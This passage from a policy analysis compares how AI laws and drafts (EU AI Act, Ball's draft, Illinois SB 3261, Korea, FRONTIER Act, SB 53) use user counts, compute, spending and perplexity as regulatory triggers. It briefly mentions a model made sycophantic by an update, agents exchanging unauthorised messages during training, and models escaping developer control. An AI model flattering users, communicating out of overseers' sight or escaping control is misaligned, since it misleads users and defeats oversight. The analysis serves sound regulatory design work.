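The table applies the three combinations to invented models, with thresholds of 10 million users and 10^26 calculations.

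| Model | Either is enough | Both are necessary | Each has its own duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and small: 50 million users, 10^24 calculations | All duties | No duties | User duties |
| Restricted and advanced: 5,000 users, 3 × 10^26 calculations | All duties | No duties | Compute duties |
| Popular and advanced: 300 million users, 3 × 10^26 calculations | All duties | All duties | All duties |

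Suppose two triggers each miss 20% of dangerous models and cover 10% of harmless ones. If these errors are independent, a law that requires only one trigger to be met misses 4% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) and covers 19% of harmless ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A law that requires both misses 36% of dangerous models (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) and covers 1% of harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1).

Meeting either trigger should be enough for a first filter, because the regulator can clear harmless models later. Requiring both makes more sense when the duty is expensive, or when the second condition is only there to spare small companies. Requiring both can't work for a duty that has to begin before release, because an unreleased model has no users, however much compute went into it.

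With separate duties, the provider of the popular small model has to test it for bias and the provider of the restricted model has to protect its weights against foreign states, but neither has to do both. The drawback is a longer law, with two thresholds to update and two sets of figures to check.

### How the EU demoted the user count

The EU considered two of these combinations while it negotiated the AI Act, and then chose a weaker role for user numbers.

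The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes three tiers of regulation that Spain proposed in October 2023, when it held the presidency of the Council, in which national governments negotiate EU laws. All foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called, would have had transparency duties, and "very capable" models, identified by their training compute, would have had further duties. The third tier would have covered widely used systems, identified by their number of registered business or retail users. The forum, an industry association, directed its detailed objections at the compute tier.

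Google argued against the user tier in its lobbying paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), saying that user numbers change over time and aren't known until after release. It added that a model with few users could have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors. Google wanted regulators to test how models perform instead, and compared this to crash tests for cars.

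Google's crash-test comparison supports counting users more than Google intended. A crash test measures how well a car protects its passengers, but to estimate how many people will be hurt, a regulator also needs to know how many of those cars are on the road. Google accepted that wider deployment might make harm from known risks more likely. Its objections are stronger against a law that imposes duties designed for the most capable models on other models because they are popular.

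Spain's next draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated November 28, contained a single category of models with systemic risk. A model would enter it if its training took more than 10^26 calculations or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

Ten thousand is a low threshold in a market with more than 30 million businesses. A modest model behind an office writing assistant could have reached it, and would then have had the same cybersecurity and risk assessment duties as the most advanced model.

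Governments were still divided. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre, reported on December 1 that France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. Negotiators reached a deal later that month, and the roles of the two triggers changed again:

| Version | Training compute | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Defines a tier of very capable models | Defines a separate tier of widely used systems |
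| November 28, 2023 | Above 10^26 calculations, systemic risk presumed | From 10,000 business users, systemic risk presumed |
| Final Act | Above 10^25 calculations, systemic risk presumed | One factor when the Commission designates a model |

The compute threshold fell to a tenth of its earlier level, while the user threshold lost its automatic effect. In Annex XIII, the European Union lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider when it designates a model by hand:

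- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the types of input and output;
- the results of capability tests;
- the model's impact on the EU market due to its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex keeps the figure of 10,000 business users in its criterion on reach. Once that many have access to a model, the Commission must presume that the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market. This presumption settles one of the seven criteria and imposes no duty by itself. The annex gives no number for end-users.

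The annex also refers to users to whom a provider has made the model available, some of whom may never use it. Suppose a cloud company with 50,000 European business customers adds a model to its catalogue. It has arguably made the model available to all of them on the first day, even if only 200 ever try it. On this reading nobody has to forecast demand, but the count includes many customers whom the model can't affect.

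The EU AI Act leaves it unclear whether wide use alone can justify a designation. Under Recital 111, which resembles the November draft, either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact due to reach should be enough. But the Act's definition of systemic risk, which Röttger and colleagues quote, covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models. The provider of a widely used model without such capabilities could argue in court that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission could reply that Annex XIII mentions "capabilities or an impact", so impact must sometimes count without capability. Röttger and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible, but a new law should specify in its definitions whether reach alone is enough.

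It is also unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model because of its reach. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and any model designated for its reach should appear there.

### Whether the EU's duties suit a popular model

Designating a popular model is useful only if the resulting duties reduce the harm that popularity causes. To examine this, Röttger and colleagues looked at the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how providers can meet their duties. The draft's four main risks were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, all of which Röttger and colleagues classify as risks from frontier capabilities. Discrimination and damage to democratic processes appeared only in a secondary list. The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the same four main risks.

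Harmful manipulation is closest to the political bias that worries Röttger and colleagues. But a model can be politically biased without anyone using it to manipulate people, so a provider could test thoroughly for manipulation without ever measuring that bias.

Röttger and colleagues found that some duties, such as protecting model weights, mainly suit frontier risks, but they judged most of the others general enough to apply to bias as well. For example, the report a provider must make on its risk assessments could include tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. They conclude that the duties "seem compatible" with risks from reach.

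A provider might fill its report with tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons and cover bias in a single paragraph, so a drafter who wants less bias in popular models has to explicitly require tests for it.

Röttger and colleagues also warn that a trigger based only on reach could dilute the Act's focus on frontier risks. If the 36 staff of the EU's model-evaluation unit supervised 12 frontier models, each model would get three people. Adding 24 popular but less capable models would reduce that to one.

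The regulator would also need a second kind of expertise, since someone who can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack may know little about measuring gender stereotypes. And because some countries see bias as a political matter rather than a safety problem, a dispute over it could weaken support for rules on frontier risks. Röttger and colleagues list these drawbacks but don't weigh them against the benefits.

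All three drawbacks are larger when popular and advanced models share one category. If popular models have their own, lighter duties, a different team or agency can supervise them. The EU already has such an arrangement for very large online services under the Digital Services Act. In its November 2023 text, the Council of the European Union included a recital to avoid duplicate work. The recital would have presumed that models built into those services met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless the models raised significant new risks. A drafter who spreads duties across two laws needs a similar rule.

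### Ball's draft: users for one duty, spending for another

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would separate the duties completely. It is a private draft of a US federal law by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI.

A developer with at least 25 million monthly active users in the US would have to publish a "model behavior specification" if minors might foreseeably use its products. The specification would describe how the developer wants its AI to behave, including the limits that no user can override and how the AI should resolve conflicting instructions. An annex would cover the protection of minors. Developers of language models made mainly for children would have to publish a specification regardless of their number of users, so the requirement would also apply to one kind of small but sensitive service.

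Ball's draft adds up users across similar products and affiliated companies, so a developer couldn't avoid the duty by splitting its service. But it counts anyone who logs in once a month and seems to leave out people who use a chatbot without logging in.

It also averages the count over 12 months, twice as long as the Digital Services Act does. Suppose a new service gains 5 million US users every month. It reaches 25 million monthly users in month 5, but if the months before launch count as zero, its average doesn't reach 25 million until month 11, when the service has 55 million users. The developer then has another 120 days to publish.

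That delay would be serious for a safety test but is tolerable for a specification. A specification lets outsiders compare what a model does with what its developer intended, but it doesn't prevent faults. OpenAI had already published a similar document, in which it instructed its models not to be sycophantic, before its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

Ball's second duty would apply to any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months. The developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers the security of unreleased weights, the company's internal use of its models, and the conditions under which it would stop training. These requirements address misalignment and theft, and would apply whether or not the company has customers.

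A spending threshold has an advantage over a training compute threshold because it applies to the whole company. A developer that reaches frontier capabilities with a smaller model may still spend billions, even if its training compute stays below the threshold. A company that cheaply copies another developer's model would not reach a spending threshold, however.

Ball's timing is less convincing. A developer that crosses the spending threshold after the law takes effect would have 120 days from the date its audited accounts first show that it did. If it passed $1 billion in February 2027 and its accounts for that year appeared in March 2028, it would have until July 2028, about 17 months after crossing the threshold. The law could use the company's budget instead, since developers plan such spending in advance.

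### Separate duties in Illinois and Korea

An Illinois bill, SB 3261, also separates the duties, but adds a minimum revenue to each trigger. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a chatbot provider would have to publish a child-safety plan if three conditions held:

- minors were likely to use the chatbot;
- it had at least 1 million monthly active users;
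- the provider and its affiliates had at least $25 million in yearly revenue.

A developer would need a plan for catastrophic risk if it had used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had at least $500 million in revenue.

A user count is a suitable trigger for the chatbot duties. The provider would have to report a child's death or injury within 15 days of discovering the incident. It would also have to publish its assessment of the risks to children by the day it put a new model into the chatbot. Because the count is of the chatbot's users, the duties would cover a new model from its first day, even if the model had no users of its own.

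The revenue condition spares small companies even when their products have many users. The maker of a free companion app with 5 million users and $3 million in revenue would have no duties, although the app's young users would be in no less danger than those of a richer company. A drafter could keep the revenue condition for outside audits and drop it for duties that cost little, such as reporting a death.

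The bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines a child-safety risk as one from "a frontier developer's foundation model" in a chatbot that the same developer operates. A company that built a companion app on someone else's model would have to write a plan for child-safety risks, but under the definition, read literally, its app could not pose any. The definition would turn separate duties into a rule that requires both many users and a very large training run. A drafter should check that the definitions used in one trigger's duties do not depend on the other trigger.

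The bill has made little visible progress. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed it on February 3, 2026, and it went to the Senate's subcommittee on AI and social media on February 18.

Korea has put separate duties into force. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, explains the rules that took effect on January 22, 2026. A foreign AI company without an office in Korea may have to appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

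- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the year.

At $20 a month, about 27,500 subscribers would bring in 10 billion won a year. Most paid services would therefore reach the revenue threshold long before they had a million daily users, so the user count matters mainly for free ones. Accepting any of the three conditions is reasonable because the duty is light and a mistake does little harm. The regulator needs someone to contact at a foreign company whether it has many Korean users or only high revenue.

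Korea's duties to identify, assess and reduce safety risks depend on other criteria, such as training compute above 10^26 calculations, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The Korean ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death. So it will take time to find out how well either set of triggers works.

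### Laws that don't count users

Some lawmakers have left out user numbers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and places further duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with New York's RAISE Act and another Illinois bill, SB 315, which the legislature had passed by June 2026. All three define a frontier model by the same amount of compute.

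In Congress, the FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The bill, H.R. 9925, was proposed on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

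The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) sorts developers who pass the compute threshold by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

| Size of developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

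A large developer would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it follows that framework. For very large developers, a licensed organisation would also assess whether the framework is good enough.

Leaving out the user count makes sense because the bill concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. To count, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, as in California's law. A slight political slant repeated across 100 million users would not count, and neither would bad advice that harmed 60 people in 60 separate conversations. Congress has addressed chatbots in separate proposals, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists five major ones.

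The revenue condition creates the same gap as a user count. A company that raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on AI development and sold nothing would not be a large developer under the bill, however powerful its models were, so it would need neither a framework nor an audit. It would also be exempt from the further duties in SB 53, which depend on revenue. Ball's spending threshold would cover such a company.

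The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its thresholds but not lower them. Raising them helps if ordinary models start to exceed 10^26 calculations. But better algorithms can make a dangerous model possible with less compute, and the regulator would then need to lower the threshold. A drafter should allow changes in both directions.

The laws and proposals compare as follows:

| Law or proposal | User trigger and its effect | Other trigger and its effect | Status |
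|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10,000 business users: a factor in designation | 10^25 calculations: systemic-risk duties | In force |
| Ball's draft | 25 million US monthly users: behaviour specification | $1 billion of research spending: catastrophic-risk framework | Private draft, 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3261 | 1 million monthly users and $25 million revenue: child-safety plan | 10^26 calculations and $500 million revenue: catastrophic-risk plan | Sent to a subcommittee in February 2026 |
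| Korea's AI Basic Act | 1 million daily users, or revenue: local representative | 10^26 calculations and other criteria: safety duties | In force, with most fines deferred |
| FRONTIER Act | None | 10^26 calculations, revenue and spending: framework and audits | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | None | 10^26 calculations, plus revenue for some duties: transparency and risk framework | In force |

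### Perplexity as an alternative to compute

A law could also replace or supplement training compute with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word, or part of a word, before seeing it. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, the same as for a choice among ten equally likely words. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity.

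Perplexity would have a clear advantage over compute as a legal trigger because it directly measures how well a model predicts text, for which compute is only a proxy. A developer who found a more efficient training method could stay below a compute threshold, but the improvement would still show up in the model's perplexity. The developer can also measure perplexity during training, long before the model has users. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act leaves room for such a trigger, since it calls for benchmarks and indicators of capability to supplement the compute threshold.

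However, some training methods can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and a perplexity threshold could push companies towards them.

Reinforcement learning is the main example, because it rewards a model for completing tasks and may not improve its predictions of ordinary text. A developer close to a perplexity threshold could keep adding capability this way without crossing it. The threshold might therefore encourage more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which OpenAI's agents first exchanged unauthorised messages.

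A law would also have to specify the test text and the unit of measurement. Different models divide text into pieces of different sizes, and smaller pieces are usually easier to predict, so perplexity per piece isn't comparable between models. A regulator could measure prediction error per character instead, and keep the test text secret so that no developer could train on it.

Perplexity could still work as an additional trigger. A model would then need closer tests if it passed either a compute threshold or a perplexity threshold. Perplexity can't replace a user count, because it doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

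### A trigger for each risk

Accidents and common misuse justify duties based on the number of users, or on the number of requests where a provider can report it.

Severe misuse needs a trigger that applies earlier than the user count, because one user of a restricted model may be enough to cause a disaster. Regulators can use compute to select models for capability tests, then use the results to decide which safeguards and checks on users the provider needs.

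For misalignment and theft, the law should require a trigger that works before training. Compute and planned spending both do, and reaching either threshold should be enough to trigger regulation, since each covers some developers that the other misses.

One company can have duties under several rows of the table below. The regulator should also be able to designate individual models, as the Commission can, in case a dangerous model stays below every threshold.

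| Risk | Trigger | When the regulator can know it | Fitting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, including bias | People who use the product or model; requests for accidents | Before release for an existing product, otherwise after release | Test for bias and bad advice; report incidents |
| Common misuse, such as fraud | Users or requests | Same as for accidents | Detect abuse and report how much the provider finds |
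| Severe misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure | Compute, then capability tests | Compute before training; test results before release | Strengthen safeguards; verify who gets access to less restricted versions |
| Misalignment, before release | Compute or research spending | Before training, from plans and budgets | Contain models during tests; monitor internal use |
| Misalignment, after release | Business users, for models already under the safety duties | After release | Prepare to withdraw the model without cutting off essential services |
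| Theft of weights | Compute or research spending; later, the number of parties that hold a copy | Before training; copies as the developer shares them | Secure the weights from the start of training |
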